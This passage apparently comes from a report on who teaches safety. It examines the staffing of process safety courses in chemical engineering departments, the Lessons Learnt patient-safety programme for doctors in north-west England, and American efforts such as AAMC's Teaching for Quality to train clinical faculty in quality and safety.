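A career in a plant gives engineers little practice at testing what students have learned and adjusting their teaching to the results. Suppose an engineer spends a class on a pump that overheated because somebody had closed the valve on its outlet. The students enjoy the story and remember it. To find out whether they would spot a similar hazard elsewhere, the engineer has to write a question about different equipment and decide what a good answer would contain. If half the students get it wrong, the engineer has to change the next class.

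The same criticism applies to many professors. *Learning to Teach Engineering Capstone Design* (2024) notes that American universities rarely, if ever, require engineering faculty to have any training in teaching. But a full-time professor usually teaches several courses a year and has colleagues to ask for advice, while a practitioner working as an adjunct may teach one evening course a year and see no colleagues. Practitioners are therefore probably at a disadvantage, though more because they have less practice at teaching than because they lack formal training.

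Loveland and Schemel's answer is to pair a teaching professor with a process safety professional. They don't explain in their abstract how the two divide the work. The obvious division would be for the professor to handle the order of topics, the assignments and the marking, and for the engineer to supply the cases and check whether the students' lists of possible failures are realistic. They also mention courses at "our institutions", Iowa State University and the University of South Florida, so they may have helped each other with two separate courses rather than co-teaching one class.

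Some professors in the 2023 survey of departments reported trouble finding real piping and instrumentation diagrams, the detailed drawings that a HAZOP team works from. One called it the biggest challenge in teaching the course. An engineer could also help here, since a practitioner may be able to obtain a real diagram or at least draw a realistic substitute.

There seems to be no good evidence on whether students learn more from any of these arrangements. Loveland and Schemel, Hohn and colleagues and the South Dakota account all describe what the teachers did but report no measure of what the students learned. The Purdue account reports only that many students find the accident investigation the highlight of the course, which is Kirkpatrick level 1 evidence at best. A fair test would be quite simple. A department that teaches its safety course in two groups could give one group an engineer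 as co-teacher, then ask both to find the hazards in an unfamiliar process. The marker should not know which group wrote which answers.

### The 2023 survey of departments

The best evidence on how departments teach process safety, and who does the teaching, comes from the survey that Ford and colleagues ran between February and May 2023. They received usable replies from 95 institutions in the United States and Canada, and compared them with three earlier surveys:

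| Year | Departments that replied | Share with a required process safety course | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% | 21 |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% | 29 |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% | 30 |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% | 42 |

The share more than doubled in 17 years, and the rise is too large and steady for differences in who replied to explain all of it. Different departments replied each time, and in 2023 the organisers emailed people they knew, who may care more about safety than the average professor. Counting only the departments known from the survey to require a course, at least about 34% of American chemical engineering graduates take one. Purdue's statement in 2026 that it is one of the few universities with a course for all final-year students looks out of date.

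Among the 42 departments that gave details of their safety courses, 62% offered three credit hours, the usual size of a full American course, and 64% placed the course in the fourth year. Half of the departments with a required course (22% of all respondents) also taught safety within other courses. Another 46% of respondents taught it only within other courses.

Ford and colleagues asked departments what they expected of students in ten technical skills, such as identifying hazards, and nine skills in managing risk, such as investigating accidents. For each skill, a department could expect nothing, or expect students to understand the idea, apply it, or evaluate and create something themselves. Departments with only a dedicated safety course tended to expect more skills, and at a higher level, than those that only spread safety through other courses. Ford and colleagues had not expected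 this, since a department could set the same goals either way.

One explanation is that a professor in charge of a safety course has to decide what students should be able to do by the end, while nobody has to decide this when the subject is spread across ten courses. But the difference may partly reflect who answered. In departments that taught safety only within other courses, 12 of 44 respondents called themselves process safety instructors, compared with 36 of 42 in departments with a required course. Respondents who don't teach the subject may not know what their colleagues expect. In every department, respondents reported expectations rather than test results.

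The survey also asked about SAChE's online modules. Of the 94 departments that answered, 37% required none of the 36 modules then available, 34% required one to five, 20% required six to 15 and 9% required more. In a follow-up paper, Ford and colleagues found that departments without a dedicated safety course were the most likely to require none, even though the modules don't need a specialist to present them.

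The same paper compared departments' expectations by the number of modules they required. Averaged across the technical skills, the share of departments that expected students to apply a skill was about 9 percentage points higher among those requiring six to 15 modules than among those requiring none. For managing risk, the gap was about 12 points. Ford and colleagues suggest that the modules may introduce the material and free class time for harder work. It is at least as likely that departments that take safety seriously both require modules and set higher goals. The comparison also relies on only 19 departments that required six to 15 modules.

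### A complaint that has lasted since 1990

Six of the departments with a required course, or about one in seven, mentioned trouble staffing it. One wrote that most students find the topic boring and that "most faculty are not eager to teach such a course". About 20 other comments, from departments with and without a course, touched on the industrial side of the subject. One respondent said the department depended on industry professionals for anything related to design or safety. Another doubted that a university could teach plant operations credibly, and would leave that to employers.

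Crowl's remark that such complaints have not changed since 1990 draws on over thirty years of listening to professors, but it doesn't measure how many departments have the problem. Twice as many departments in the surveys had a required course in 2023 as in 2006, and each of them had found somebody to teach it. The complaint can stay the same while fewer departments have reason to make it. A department also tends to notice a shortage of instructors only when it tries to run a course, so growth in required courses could even produce more complaints.

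For departments without a required course, the timetable seems to be a bigger obstacle. Twenty-four of them described difficulty fitting safety into the core curriculum, and 11 of those mentioned limits on credits. An engineer willing to teach for free would not make room for a new course. The American survey of medical schools found a similar pattern, with more directors complaining about a lack of faculty time than about a lack of trained faculty.

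The growth in courses does not show that their instructors are well qualified, since a department can give the course to whoever is available. Ford and colleagues tried to check instructors' backgrounds by searching LinkedIn and university web pages for the respondents who called themselves process safety instructors. Only 12 were in departments that spread safety across their courses, 19 in those with just a required safety course and 17 in those with both. The researchers could find no employment history for two of the 48, and online profiles may also leave out old jobs.

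Surprisingly, instructors in the departments without a required course were more likely to have worked in industry, although those with industrial experience in the other departments had typically spent longer there. The most likely reason is selection. Anyone who teaches a course called Process Safety is a process safety instructor, with or without industrial experience. In a department with no such course, the few professors who describe themselves that way are probably the ones who came from industry. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which kind of department has the more experienced faculty.

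Ford and colleagues also compared the safety instructors with those who teach capstone design, another subject for which departments want industrial experience. More of the design instructors had at least some industrial experience. The researchers concluded that the worry about inexperienced safety instructors was justified. That seems right, but with data on 46 people and no similar figures from earlier years, nobody can tell whether the situation is better or worse than in 1990.

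### When the one experienced instructor leaves

A department that relies on one engineer can lose its safety expertise when that person leaves. Michigan Tech was better placed than most because Crowl's post was an endowed chair in process safety, which gave the department dedicated funding and a clear reason to replace him. Even so, the chair stood empty for more than two years after he retired. Andre Da Costa, who had worked at Chevron, Corning and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, took it in November 2017 (Michigan Tech's *2017-2018 ChE Newsletter* (2018)). A department whose instructor is an adjunct on a one-course contract has no money set aside for a successor and no vacant post to advertise.

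Turnover among practitioners can also be quick. Mullins (2023), in *Letter from the Chair*, reports that Kurt Rickard, a professor of practice at Michigan Tech, retired after four years, during which he helped rebuild the process control course and co-taught a laboratory. The professor who had led the capstone design course for over 30 years retired the same summer. Mentzer and Louvar show that an engineer's second career can last a decade or more, but someone who starts teaching at 60 will usually leave sooner than someone who starts at 30.

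When an engineer who teaches the course leaves, how much of it remains depends on what others have learned by then. At a panel discussion during AIChE's 2023 annual meeting, which Ford and colleagues summarise in their follow-up paper, professors discussed how to persuade colleagues to teach process safety. They recommended having a "safety champion" on the faculty, which is sensible but again leaves the department dependent on one person. They also suggested co-teaching to help professors take on new material. A professor who had taught alongside an engineer could probably run most of the course after the engineer left.

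The panel's most practical idea was a summer retreat where professors review their courses together and check that each one covers the safety content it should. The organisers can also remind colleagues that their courses have to fit into a department, and point out who can help with what. A retreat requires no new post, but it does need a head of department who can get everyone to come, and it works best while the experienced engineer is still there to answer questions.

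## A half-day course for senior doctors in north-west England

Chemical engineering departments often have to look outside the university for someone who knows how plants fail, but hospitals already have plenty of senior doctors who have seen care go wrong. A course for these doctors can therefore concentrate on how to analyse an incident and lead a discussion about it, and it can be short. Lessons Learnt, a programme that began in north-west England in 2010, gave senior doctors half a day of training, then had them guide junior doctors through incidents the juniors had seen.

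Maria Ahmed devised the programme as a newly qualified doctor, according to FMLM's *Foundation doctors leading the way to a no-blame culture*, a first-year doctor's account of the sessions. British doctors spend their first two years after medical school in the Foundation Programme, moving between hospital and community placements. Greater Manchester, Lancashire and Cumbria had 1,076 of these trainees at 16 sites, none of which taught patient safety explicitly. But every site had compulsory teaching for them, typically half a day a week, in time protected from ward work.

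Ahmed first checked whether the trainees could supply the cases. For *Junior doctors' reflections on patient safety* (2012), Ahmed, Arora and colleagues read every reflective entry in the portfolios of first-year doctors at one hospital trust, looking for incidents that had harmed a patient or could have. In a 2013 doctoral thesis, *Embedding patient safety into postgraduate medical education*, Ahmed concluded that such incidents were a workable basis for teaching.

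### Recruiting and training the senior doctors

*Building a safer foundation* (Ahmed, Arora and colleagues, 2014) describes how the programme started. In September 2010 the North Western Deanery, which ran postgraduate medical training in the region, and safety researchers from Imperial College London held a half-day conference for the people who would have to make the programme work. The organisers asked the director of each site to back the programme and the site's administrator to handle the arrangements.

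The administrators also sent out a flyer to recruit senior doctors. The organisers wanted at least three per site, or 48 in all, and 101 volunteered. They took 57, first come, first served. About 80% of the volunteers were consultants (fully trained specialists) and the rest were well advanced in specialist training. By 2012 the organisers had appointed 122 of 216 volunteers from 20 hospitals. There was no shortage of willing teachers, although the doctors who answered the flyer fastest were probably keener than their colleagues.

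Safety specialists from Imperial taught the half-day course, which was free and accredited by the Royal College of Physicians. It covered the theory of patient safety, root cause analysis, and how to run a small-group discussion. The doctors also learned what they were expected to do in the programme and took home a handbook with advice on getting trainees to take part and on what to do if a case raised a serious concern.

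Thirty-four trainees also took the half-day training. The organisers had picked them from 80 applicants to be local "leads", roughly one for each year group at each site. Their job was to find colleagues willing to present a case, which saved the senior doctors most of that work.

### An hour on one incident

Each site began in January 2011 with a launch session consisting of a ten-minute questionnaire, a 20-minute lecture on the basics and a half-hour practice discussion. Each month after that, a trainee presented a real incident. The following case is invented, but two improvement projects that came out of the real sessions concerned insulin.

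A first-year doctor on a night shift prescribes insulin on a sliding scale, a schedule that sets each dose by the patient's latest blood sugar reading. By morning the patient's blood sugar is dangerously low. A nurse notices and treats it, and the patient recovers.

The doctor has ten minutes to tell the story. The trainees then spend half an hour on a root cause analysis, using a form the organisers adapted from a method called the London Protocol. They might find that the doctor was covering four wards, that the patient had stopped eating, that two wards used different scales, and that nobody had mentioned any of this at the evening handover. The senior doctor's main task is to keep the trainees looking for causes when they want to stop at "the doctor should have checked".

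The last 20 minutes are for lessons and next steps. A trainee might agree to ask the pharmacy about a single insulin chart for the whole hospital, which would remove one source of confusion. A reminder to be careful would probably achieve little. The organisers also encouraged trainees to report the incident through the hospital's usual system.

Attendance at foundation teaching averaged 70%, so a typical session would have had about two dozen trainees discussing a mistake that one of them might have made. Chelcie Jewitt, the doctor who wrote the account for FMLM, contrasts these sessions with morbidity and mortality meetings, where doctors review deaths and complications. Jewitt found that the support of other trainees lessened the guilt of talking about a case.

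### What the senior doctors learned and did

The organisers tested the senior doctors before the course, straight after it and eight months later. *Building capacity and capability for patient safety education* (Ahmed, Arora and colleagues, 2013) reports median scores of 70%, 80% and 90%. The rise from 80% to 90% after the course is odd, because people usually forget some of what a course has taught them.

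One explanation is that the doctors learned the material properly by teaching it. Someone who has led two or three root cause analyses has had to explain the method and answer questions about it. The doctors may also have remembered the test, if the questions were the same each time.

Another explanation is that doctors with higher scores were more likely to take the last test. Suppose 100 doctors finish the course, and 30 of them score 70%, 40 score 80% and 30 score 90%, so the median is 80%. If only the 30 top scorers and ten of the middle group take the test eight months later, the median rises to 90% even if nobody has learned anything. The published abstract does not say how many doctors took the last test, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise this explains. The safest conclusion is that the doctors who took it had not forgotten much.

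The results for teaching are more useful. Between January 2011 and July 2012, 88 of the 122 doctors (72%) led a total of 213 sessions. This looks like a count of sessions that took place, which is better evidence than a professor reporting on a questionnaire that a workshop changed a course. The commitment was light, since the 88 doctors averaged 2.4 sessions each over the 19 months.

Taken together, the two papers are evidence that the first recruits taught more than the later ones. Ahmed and colleagues report that the original 57 led 165 sessions by July 2011, with at least one each. If the counts in both papers were made in the same way, only 31 of the 65 doctors appointed later had led a session by July 2012, and the sites held 48 more sessions in the second year. Some of the later recruits had less time to get started. There was also less for each doctor to do, because five sessions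 a year for each of two year groups at 16 sites comes to 160, or little more than one for each of 122 doctors. Or the organisers may have counted less carefully once the first evaluation was over. The 72% of doctors who had led a session probably includes nearly all of the first group and about half of the second.

Walton and Barraclough (2013), in *Clinical supervisors*, an editorial published with the first paper, report that 89% of participants agreed to stay involved in patient safety but only 68% agreed to support the training of later groups. The main obstacle the senior doctors reported was their clinical work. The editorial places the deanery in London rather than north-west England, so its figures deserve a little caution.

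The study had no control group, which weakens the evidence on test scores more than the evidence on teaching, because nobody would have led a Lessons Learnt session without the programme. But some of these doctors already knew a fair amount about safety and could perhaps have led a session with the handbook alone. A trial that gave half of them the course and the other half only the handbook would have shown what the course added.

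### What changed among the junior doctors

The trainees' average score on a knowledge test rose from 51.1% in January 2011 to 57.6% in July, a modest gain of about a third of the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores among trainees). The share who felt confident analysing an incident rose by 26 percentage points, so their confidence may have grown faster than their knowledge. Their feelings about error and beliefs about safety hardly changed, but both had been positive from the start.

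The trainees also said they were reporting more incidents, with the average rising from 0.67 per trainee in the six months before the programme to 1.18 in the six months after it began. More reports are generally a good sign, since junior doctors report few of the incidents they see. If the increase is real, it is a change in behaviour, which is level 3 on the Kirkpatrick scale.

There are two reasons to doubt it. Foundation doctors start work in August, so the first-years who answered in January had worked as doctors for only about five of the previous six months, and had spent much of that time getting used to the job. They would probably have reported more in the spring anyway.

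The number of trainees who responded also fell, from 737 in January to 428 in July. Multiplying the number of respondents by their average number of reports gives about 494 reports in the first period and 505 in the second. If the 428 had all answered in January too, and everyone who dropped out had reported nothing, the average for those 428 would have risen only from 1.15 to 1.18. That is an extreme assumption, but if keener trainees were more likely to answer both times, that would still explain part of the increase.

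The organisers also tried to measure level 4, results. Half of the trainee leads sent in records, which listed 32 improvement projects at various stages. The trainees' projects included a simpler insulin protocol for a whole hospital trust, protected time for handovers on an assessment unit, and a larger desk. These are sensible responses to the kind of problem a root cause analysis finds, and most courses can't show as much. Nobody measured whether the projects prevented harm, and participants complained that they had too little support to follow up the actions they had agreed.

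Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They had a contract to deliver the programme across the whole region, which they say ruled out a comparative trial. If the contract had allowed it, they could have started half the sites in January and the rest in August, which would have given them a comparison group for seven months. They were evaluating their own programme, and three of them received consultancy fees for the project.

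### Why half a day could be enough

The course could be short mainly because the organisers had already done most of the preparation. Doctors who finished the half-day at Lessons Learnt had a one-hour format with a form to follow. A trainee brought the case to each session, and the doctors could draw on their years on the wards for much of the rest. Professors who came home from a chemical plant, by contrast, had to decide what to teach, find room for it in a course and write the problems.

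The trainees were also already available. The sessions replaced teaching that the sites considered redundant, so nobody had to argue for extra hours. Yu, Fontana and Darzi (2016), in *Evaluation of Education and Training Interventions for Patient Safety*, found that National Health Service (NHS) staff who missed safety training mostly blamed a lack of protected time. The trainees had protected time but the senior doctors apparently did not, which may be why sites found it harder to get a senior doctor for a session than to find an hour for it.

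Administrators handled scheduling, and the trainee leads had an incentive to make the sessions happen because the role looked good on a job application. Three of the 16 sites missed the target of five sessions, in each case with their second-year doctors. The organisers suspected that these trainees lost interest once they had secured their next job, typically by March.

The programme was cheap. The grants and sponsorship that Imperial College London lists for it total just under £50,000 between 2010 and 2012, though research funding also supported the team. The main extra costs were a project manager for one day a week, the launch conference and the training. These costs exclude the senior doctors' time. If a half-day is three and a half hours, the first 57 spent about 200 hours on the course and 165 hours leading sessions by July 2011, so the training would have been worth the time only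 if they kept leading sessions.

Walton and Barraclough wanted only doctors accredited in patient safety to supervise trainees, with a programme like this one as the model. Lessons Learnt gives limited support for that, because it showed only that volunteers could lead an occasional session from a prepared format. Supervisors with no interest in safety would have to apply it every day on the ward, without a form or an administrator, and half a day seems unlikely to prepare anyone for that.

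### How far it spread and what remains

By 2012–13, Lessons Learnt was in its third year and had trained more than 150 senior doctors. Its founder, Ahmed-Drake, reports in a set of slides titled *Lessons Learnt* that it continued across the north-west and spread to three other foundation schools, in north-west London, the area south of London and the east of England. A project summary from Imperial College London puts the total at more than 28 hospitals and 2,000 trainees.

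The trainee total is weak evidence that the course spread beyond the north-west. The region had 1,076 trainees in the first year, and newcomers would have replaced roughly half of them each summer, so the region alone would have passed 2,000 by the third year. The 28 hospitals are better evidence, since only about 20 of them are in the original region.

The programme has probably ended, at least under its own name, apparently without an announcement. The last clear evidence that it was running dates from about 2014. The teaching time it used still exists in places. Warrington and Halton Teaching Hospitals' *Foundation Programme (Years 1 and 2)* describes a protected half-day each week but does not mention Lessons Learnt. This omission is weak evidence that the programme has ended, because Warrington lies outside the three areas where it began.

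Meanwhile, safety training in the NHS has become national. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *National Patient Safety Syllabus* (2020) grew out of a 2019 NHS strategy. NHS Somerset's *Patient safety education* says that the syllabus applies to every employee and has five levels, and that the NHS encourages all staff to complete the first. The syllabus reaches far more people than Lessons Learnt did, but it does not by itself bring a senior doctor and two dozen juniors together to discuss an incident from their own wards.

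The method of analysis has lasted better than the programme. Charles Vincent, who helped to design and evaluate Lessons Learnt, co-wrote a new edition of the London Protocol, which Q community's *Systems analysis of clinical incidents* dates to 2024. In *London Protocol*, Vincent, Adams and colleagues say that it works for quick team discussions as well as long investigations, so a hospital that wanted to revive the monthly hour could still use it. The hospital would also need someone to recruit the senior doctors and new trainee leads every year, because the old leads move on.

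## Teaching for Quality: the American plan to train all clinical faculty by 2022

Lessons Learnt needed senior doctors willing to lead an occasional session. In 2013 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, published a far more ambitious plan. Its goal was that within a decade all clinical faculty in the United States would know enough about patient safety and quality improvement to practise both and teach them in their everyday work.

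*Teaching for Quality*, by Headrick, Baron and colleagues, sets out the plan. Seven of the ten authors were academics and three worked for the AAMC. They saw a large gap in teaching, and cited a review of more than 16,000 studies of quality improvement courses for clinicians that found only 39 that both described a curriculum well and evaluated it objectively. They also described how they wanted medical schools and teaching hospitals to look in 2022, which makes their plan easier to judge than most.

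### Proficient, expert and master

Headrick and colleagues used an existing scale of skill that runs from novice to master. A new medical student is a novice, and a resident should be "competent" by the end of training. Faculty had to go further:

| Level | Who should reach it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | Every graduating resident | Analyses and improves care, but relies on outside prompts to decide what to work on |
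| Proficient | All clinical faculty | Chooses problems without outside prompts and shares the analysis with trainees |
| Expert educator | Some faculty | Designs courses, teaches them and assesses what people learn |
| Master | A few faculty | Does all this and publishes research on it |

For example, a competent doctor might look into a ward's rate of blood clots after a warning from the hospital, while a proficient one would check it regularly and discuss it with the residents. An expert educator would build a course around such data. A master would study whether the course worked and publish the results.

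The levels are sensible, but nobody had a good test for them. The detailed list of behaviours at each level was only a draft for comment. The AAMC was already asking faculty to rate their own competence, and Headrick and colleagues acknowledged that somebody would have to check those ratings independently. Some of their examples of proficiency, such as practising evidence-based medicine and working well in a team, were so broad that a doctor who had never heard of root cause analysis could honestly claim both.

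The plan had two aims, the second much harder than the first. The first was for every medical school and teaching hospital to have access to a "critical mass" of faculty who could lead the teaching. A hospital might manage that with a dozen enthusiasts, or by sharing a few experts with its neighbours. The second was for all clinical faculty to be proficient in the subject, which the Lucian Leape Institute's panel had also wanted. That meant reaching every surgeon and psychiatrist who supervised a trainee, including those with no interest in it.

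### What hospitals and universities had to change

Headrick and colleagues did not expect courses to be enough. They thought faculty could teach quality improvement well only in a hospital that practised it, because trainees tend to copy what they see. Trainees also needed data on how patients fared, but hospitals often kept this data separate from teaching.

Faculty needed a career reason to take part, because many universities still valued traditional research above work on safety. *Teaching for Quality* recommended giving credit for safety work in promotion decisions and paying part of the salaries of faculty who studied it. Departments could require proficiency from anyone who didn't respond to these incentives. Leaders would also have to support the time faculty spent on this work, and the medical school and the hospital would have to pursue the same aims.

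The AAMC controlled almost none of these conditions. It could recommend protected time, but hospitals decided whether a cardiologist got a free afternoon to teach. Accreditation helped only partly. The council that accredits residency programmes already required skills in improving care, but according to Headrick and colleagues, the accreditor of medical schools had no equivalent requirement.

### A certificate for people who already knew the subject

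The AAMC could, however, run a certificate programme, also called Teaching for Quality, which took up to 30 faculty at a single institution and lasted 15 to 18 months. *Delivering the AAMC “Teaching for Quality” Program through a Community-Based GME Collaborative* (Church, Corser and colleagues, 2018) describes the original design. Participants identified a gap in their institution's safety teaching, designed a project to fill it, carried out the project and assessed its effect. They then had to present or publish the results.

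Most of the formal teaching took place in a day-and-a-half workshop. *Information Session* (Nash and Skoufalos, 2014) gives the agenda for a November 2014 workshop at Thomas Jefferson University. Applicants needed formal training in safety or quality improvement and experience applying it, so the workshop could concentrate on how to teach. Sessions covered how adults learn, how to set objectives, how to assess learners and how to win over colleagues. Two one-hour sessions covered how to plan an evaluation using the Kirkpatrick levels.

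In an invented example of a project, a surgeon notices that her residents hear about root cause analysis but never do one. At the workshop, she sets a goal that every second-year resident will lead an analysis by June, and works out who has to agree and how she will judge the results. Over the next year, she runs the sessions, compares the residents' analyses with those of the previous year's group, and presents a poster.

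The programme was therefore for future expert educators, not for beginners. Headrick and colleagues expected these experts to bring their colleagues up to proficiency, with help from the basic courses that already existed. This cascade would give each graduate a heavy teaching load. Suppose a school has 1,200 clinical faculty and trains a full cohort of 30. Each graduate would have to train 39 colleagues, on top of seeing patients and supervising residents. If only half of the graduates trained anyone, those 15 would have to train 78 each.

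### Teams in San Francisco

The University of California, San Francisco, needed to train many faculty members, but a programme for individuals can take only a few people at a time, as van Schaik, Chang and colleagues explain in *Jump-Starting Faculty Development in Quality Improvement and Patient Safety Education* (2019). Robert Baron, who co-wrote the national plan, also worked on the San Francisco version.

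In January 2015, 35 faculty attended the first workshop. They worked in teams on five projects in areas the university had already identified as priorities, instead of each designing a project. They made online modules for faculty new to the subject, a tool kit for residency programmes, and a module for the doctors who run medical students' placements. They also wrote guidelines for including early-stage students in improvement projects and set up a local certificate in teaching quality and safety. All five projects were in place by autumn 2016.

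A group of 35 is barely larger than the standard 30, so the workshop itself could not train many more faculty. A session that one person designs for her own residents might disappear when she changes jobs, but the online modules and local certificate that the teams made can train people who never went to the workshop. Van Schaik and colleagues report that the number of faculty with expertise in teaching the subject then grew rapidly. They give no figure in their abstract, and a module can be in place without many people using it.

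### A consortium of community hospitals in Michigan

A community hospital may struggle to find 30 suitable faculty, let alone experts to coach them. Michigan State University's College of Osteopathic Medicine belongs to a consortium of 37 community hospitals and seven health centres, with 176 residency programmes between them. The college offered the certificate to faculty from across the consortium, the first time anyone had run the programme this way.

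The first group, in 2015–16, had 19 participants from 13 of the consortium's members. The second, in 2017–18, had 15 from ten. Two people withdrew from the first group and three from the second, mostly because they changed jobs or had too much else to do. The remaining 29 all developed projects, 26 in total, three of which were done in pairs. So about 85% of those who started seem to have completed the programme, which is a good result for busy doctors over more than a year.

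Church and colleagues, who ran the programme, had planned for three barriers:

- **Time.** They gave the hospitals' leaders a month-by-month estimate of the work before recruiting anyone, and applicants signed a four-page contract accepting it.
- **Training and experience.** Most participants had never developed a project like this, so the organisers suggested introductory online modules and gave each participant a coach.
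- **Resources.** A shared website held more than 300 files, including project templates and guides to research ethics applications.

Even so, hospitals varied widely. Some had a capable quality improvement department and staff who could extract data, while others had slow ethics reviews or faculty who resisted the projects. Church and colleagues also suspected that the workshop, which the AAMC had designed for people with training and experience, was less useful for novices.

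The completion rate is weak evidence of how many participants went on to teach safety. Only about half of the projects tested ways of teaching safety or quality improvement. Most of the rest tried to improve care directly, for example by shortening waits for surgery or checking patients for severe sepsis, which a doctor can do without teaching anyone. The organisers had advertised the programme partly as a way to meet accreditors' demands for scholarly work, and either kind of project could meet them.

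The scale was also small. Even if all 29 stayed in their jobs and taught, the consortium would have had one for every six residency programmes.

### How many people the programme trained

The AAMC does not seem to have published how many people or institutions it has trained. The accounts from San Francisco and Michigan cover 69 people who started the programme. There must have been others, but nothing suggests that the total came close to 3,780, which is what one full cohort at each of 126 medical schools would have produced. Even that many experts would still have had to train the rest of the clinical faculty.

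The AAMC has since relaunched the programme as a virtual course. AAMC's *Teaching for Quality (Te4Q)* links the updated content to national priorities for better care and to accreditors' rising requirements, but does not explain the move online. An online course can enrol people from any hospital without sending instructors there, which would help a programme that had reached too few people. The pandemic may also have been a reason.

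The certificate's requirements also appear to have changed. Participants originally had to carry out a project and assess its impact, but now they have to design and present a teaching activity. If they can now qualify with a plan alone, the certificate is weaker evidence that its holders teach.

### What inspectors found from 2022

Nobody seems to have counted how many clinical faculty were proficient in 2022. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American residency programmes, ran the closest thing to a national check. Between 2012 and 2025 it sent inspectors to teaching hospitals to interview residents, faculty and executives about safety and other subjects. Hospitals had to accept the visits, which were meant to give them feedback rather than pass or fail them.

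Early results were poor. The inspectors' 2016 report found that residents, fellows and faculty often did not know what counted as a patient safety event, according to the American Medical Association's *5 steps to better patient safety training for residents, fellows*. ACGME's *CLER Health Care Disparities Issue Brief* adds that some hospitals invested more than others in training faculty in safety and quality.

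The last national report covers visits to 181 institutions between June 2022 and March 2025, beginning in the AAMC's target year. In *CLER National Report of Findings 2025*, Koh, Wagner and colleagues write that faculty have often had "little exposure to the fundamentals of patient safety" or to how to teach them. They recommend protected time, support and professional development, much as Headrick and colleagues did twelve years earlier.

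This was a committee's judgement, based on inspectors' overall impressions, and the committee gave no figure for how many faculty lacked the training. Some more specific findings support it. Programme directors, the faculty who run residency programmes, disagreed widely with one another and with residents about what counted as a formal investigation of an incident. In many hospitals, doctors cited as examples physician-only meetings, such as morbidity and mortality conferences, which lacked the features of a proper investigation. In 83% of hospitals, fewer than one in ten residents knew which methods the hospital used to improve care. If all their supervisors had been proficient, more residents would surely have heard of these methods.

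Faculty may be at least as willing to report safety problems as the residents and fellows they teach. Only 38.5% of faculty had personally reported an adverse event, near miss or unsafe condition in the past year, but some of the others may have seen nothing to report. Among residents and fellows, 72.0% had experienced such an event at the hospital, and 55.6% of those had reported it themselves. That is about 40% of all residents and fellows, over their whole time at the hospital rather than a single year.

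Trends were mixed at the 96 hospitals that inspectors visited in all four rounds. At the median hospital, the share of senior residents and fellows who said they had joined a team investigation of an incident rose from 40% in the first round to 61% in the last. (But many residents told inspectors on the wards that they had never taken part in one.) The share who received feedback on an incident report fell from 50% to 36%. Among those who had done an improvement project, the share whose project served the hospital's goals fell from 56% to 43%. That last decline is especially bad for the AAMC's plan, which depended on teaching and hospital care having the same aims.

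The pandemic explains some of this, since Koh and colleagues found that hospitals' safety work had been slow to recover from it, but it cannot explain the poor results in 2016. The inspections ended in late 2025, so there will be no fifth round to show whether faculty catch up.

Basic knowledge may be the easiest part to fix. Sonstein and Hommel's *Development of a Train-the-Trainer Quality Improvement Curriculum* (2024) describes a two-hour workshop for faculty in medicine, nursing and related professions at the University of Texas Medical Branch. The median score on a knowledge test was 36% before the workshop and 77% a month later. With only 23 participants, this is weak evidence about faculty elsewhere, but it suggests that progress toward universal proficiency stalled less because the material is hard than because most faculty never got the training, or never had the time and support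 to use it.

### Smaller targets and local groups

Some supporters of the plan described more modest targets well before 2022. The 2017 editorial *Reflections, Predictions, and Admonitions* urged medical schools to carry out the plan's key recommendations, which it summarised as having at least one or two experts in every clinical department. It also lamented the shortage of well-trained faculty.

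By 2021, Choi, Moriates and colleagues, in *CLER Pursuing Excellence*, described a scale on which all faculty would be competent, with basic knowledge and some experience of improving care. The original plan had set competence as the standard for a graduating resident. Baron, one of the people behind that plan, was also an author of the later paper, which described a lower and probably more realistic standard for all faculty.

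Local groups of educators have done better. Choi and colleagues report on eight institutions that spent four years from 2016 trying to bring residency training and hospital care closer together. At Our Lady of the Lake in Louisiana, faculty received a weekly email with material for a 15-minute conversation on ward rounds about safety or quality. Like the form at Lessons Learnt, this let doctors teach without designing anything. Dell Medical School in Texas asked colleagues and trainees to nominate doctors who already taught safety well at the bedside, then brought the winners together to improve their teaching. San Francisco made safety work count towards promotion and began paying doctors who coached improvement work.

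These programmes met some of the conditions that Headrick and colleagues had set, but the eight institutions were not typical. They had applied to join a national project and received expert coaching and a chance to pitch their plans to hospital executives. Even so, when each had to choose one of four areas to start with, none chose faculty development. Nearly all of their faculty programmes then ran short of time and money, or found that the hospital and the people in charge of residency training wanted different things.

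One remedy was to appoint leaders with a defined role on both sides. At Children's National Hospital in Washington, the leaders of an academy for faculty and staff trained in quality improvement report to both the official responsible for residency training and the hospital's chief quality and safety officer. This makes it harder for either official to leave faculty training to the other.

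## National training for medical educators, from three days to a year or more

A hospital with no experts in teaching safety has nobody to start a local group like those in Louisiana or Texas, but one of its doctors can train elsewhere. Three American programmes have recruited individuals from all over the country, whereas Teaching for Quality usually trained a group from one institution. The Quality and Safety Educators Academy lasts two and a half days. The Health Systems Science Scholars Program, which has now ended, took a year of part-time work. The veterans' health system pays fellows to spend most of a year on patient safety.

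### Two and a half days with a coach at the table

The Society of Hospital Medicine, a professional body for doctors who specialise in inpatient care, launched the Academy in 2012. Oyler, Myers and colleagues, who helped organise it, describe the planning in *Maximizing impact of faculty development through purposeful design*. The organisers limited attendance to 100 people a year so that a coach could work with each table. Attendees heard a short talk, then immediately practised on a case and received feedback. Every case went through two rounds of peer review and came with a guide for the coaches, whom the organisers also trained.

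The attendees practised coaching as well as the content. In one such exercise, a doctor might play a resident who wants to reduce falls on a ward but hasn't decided how to measure them. Another doctor would have to help without taking over the project. Telling the resident to count falls per 1,000 patient days would be quicker, but then the resident would not learn how to choose a measure for the next project. The coach at the table would listen and comment on the second doctor's questions.

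The Academy also taught attendees to design their own courses. Lessons Learnt could give every senior doctor the same format because its sites had similar trainees and teaching slots. The Academy's attendees worked at hospitals with different timetables and needs, so the organisers chose not to prescribe a single course. This makes the training useful to more hospitals, but leaves each attendee with more work to do afterwards.

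The design has changed little. In the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Agenda* (2025), the first session after the introductions covers how to design and assess a curriculum, and attendees return to the subject that afternoon in small mentor groups. The next day is mostly about methods of improvement, measurement and leading change. The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) also offers a template letter for attendees to ask an employer for money or time off to attend, but the letter doesn't commit the hospital to anything afterwards.

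### What 444 projects say about 507 doctors

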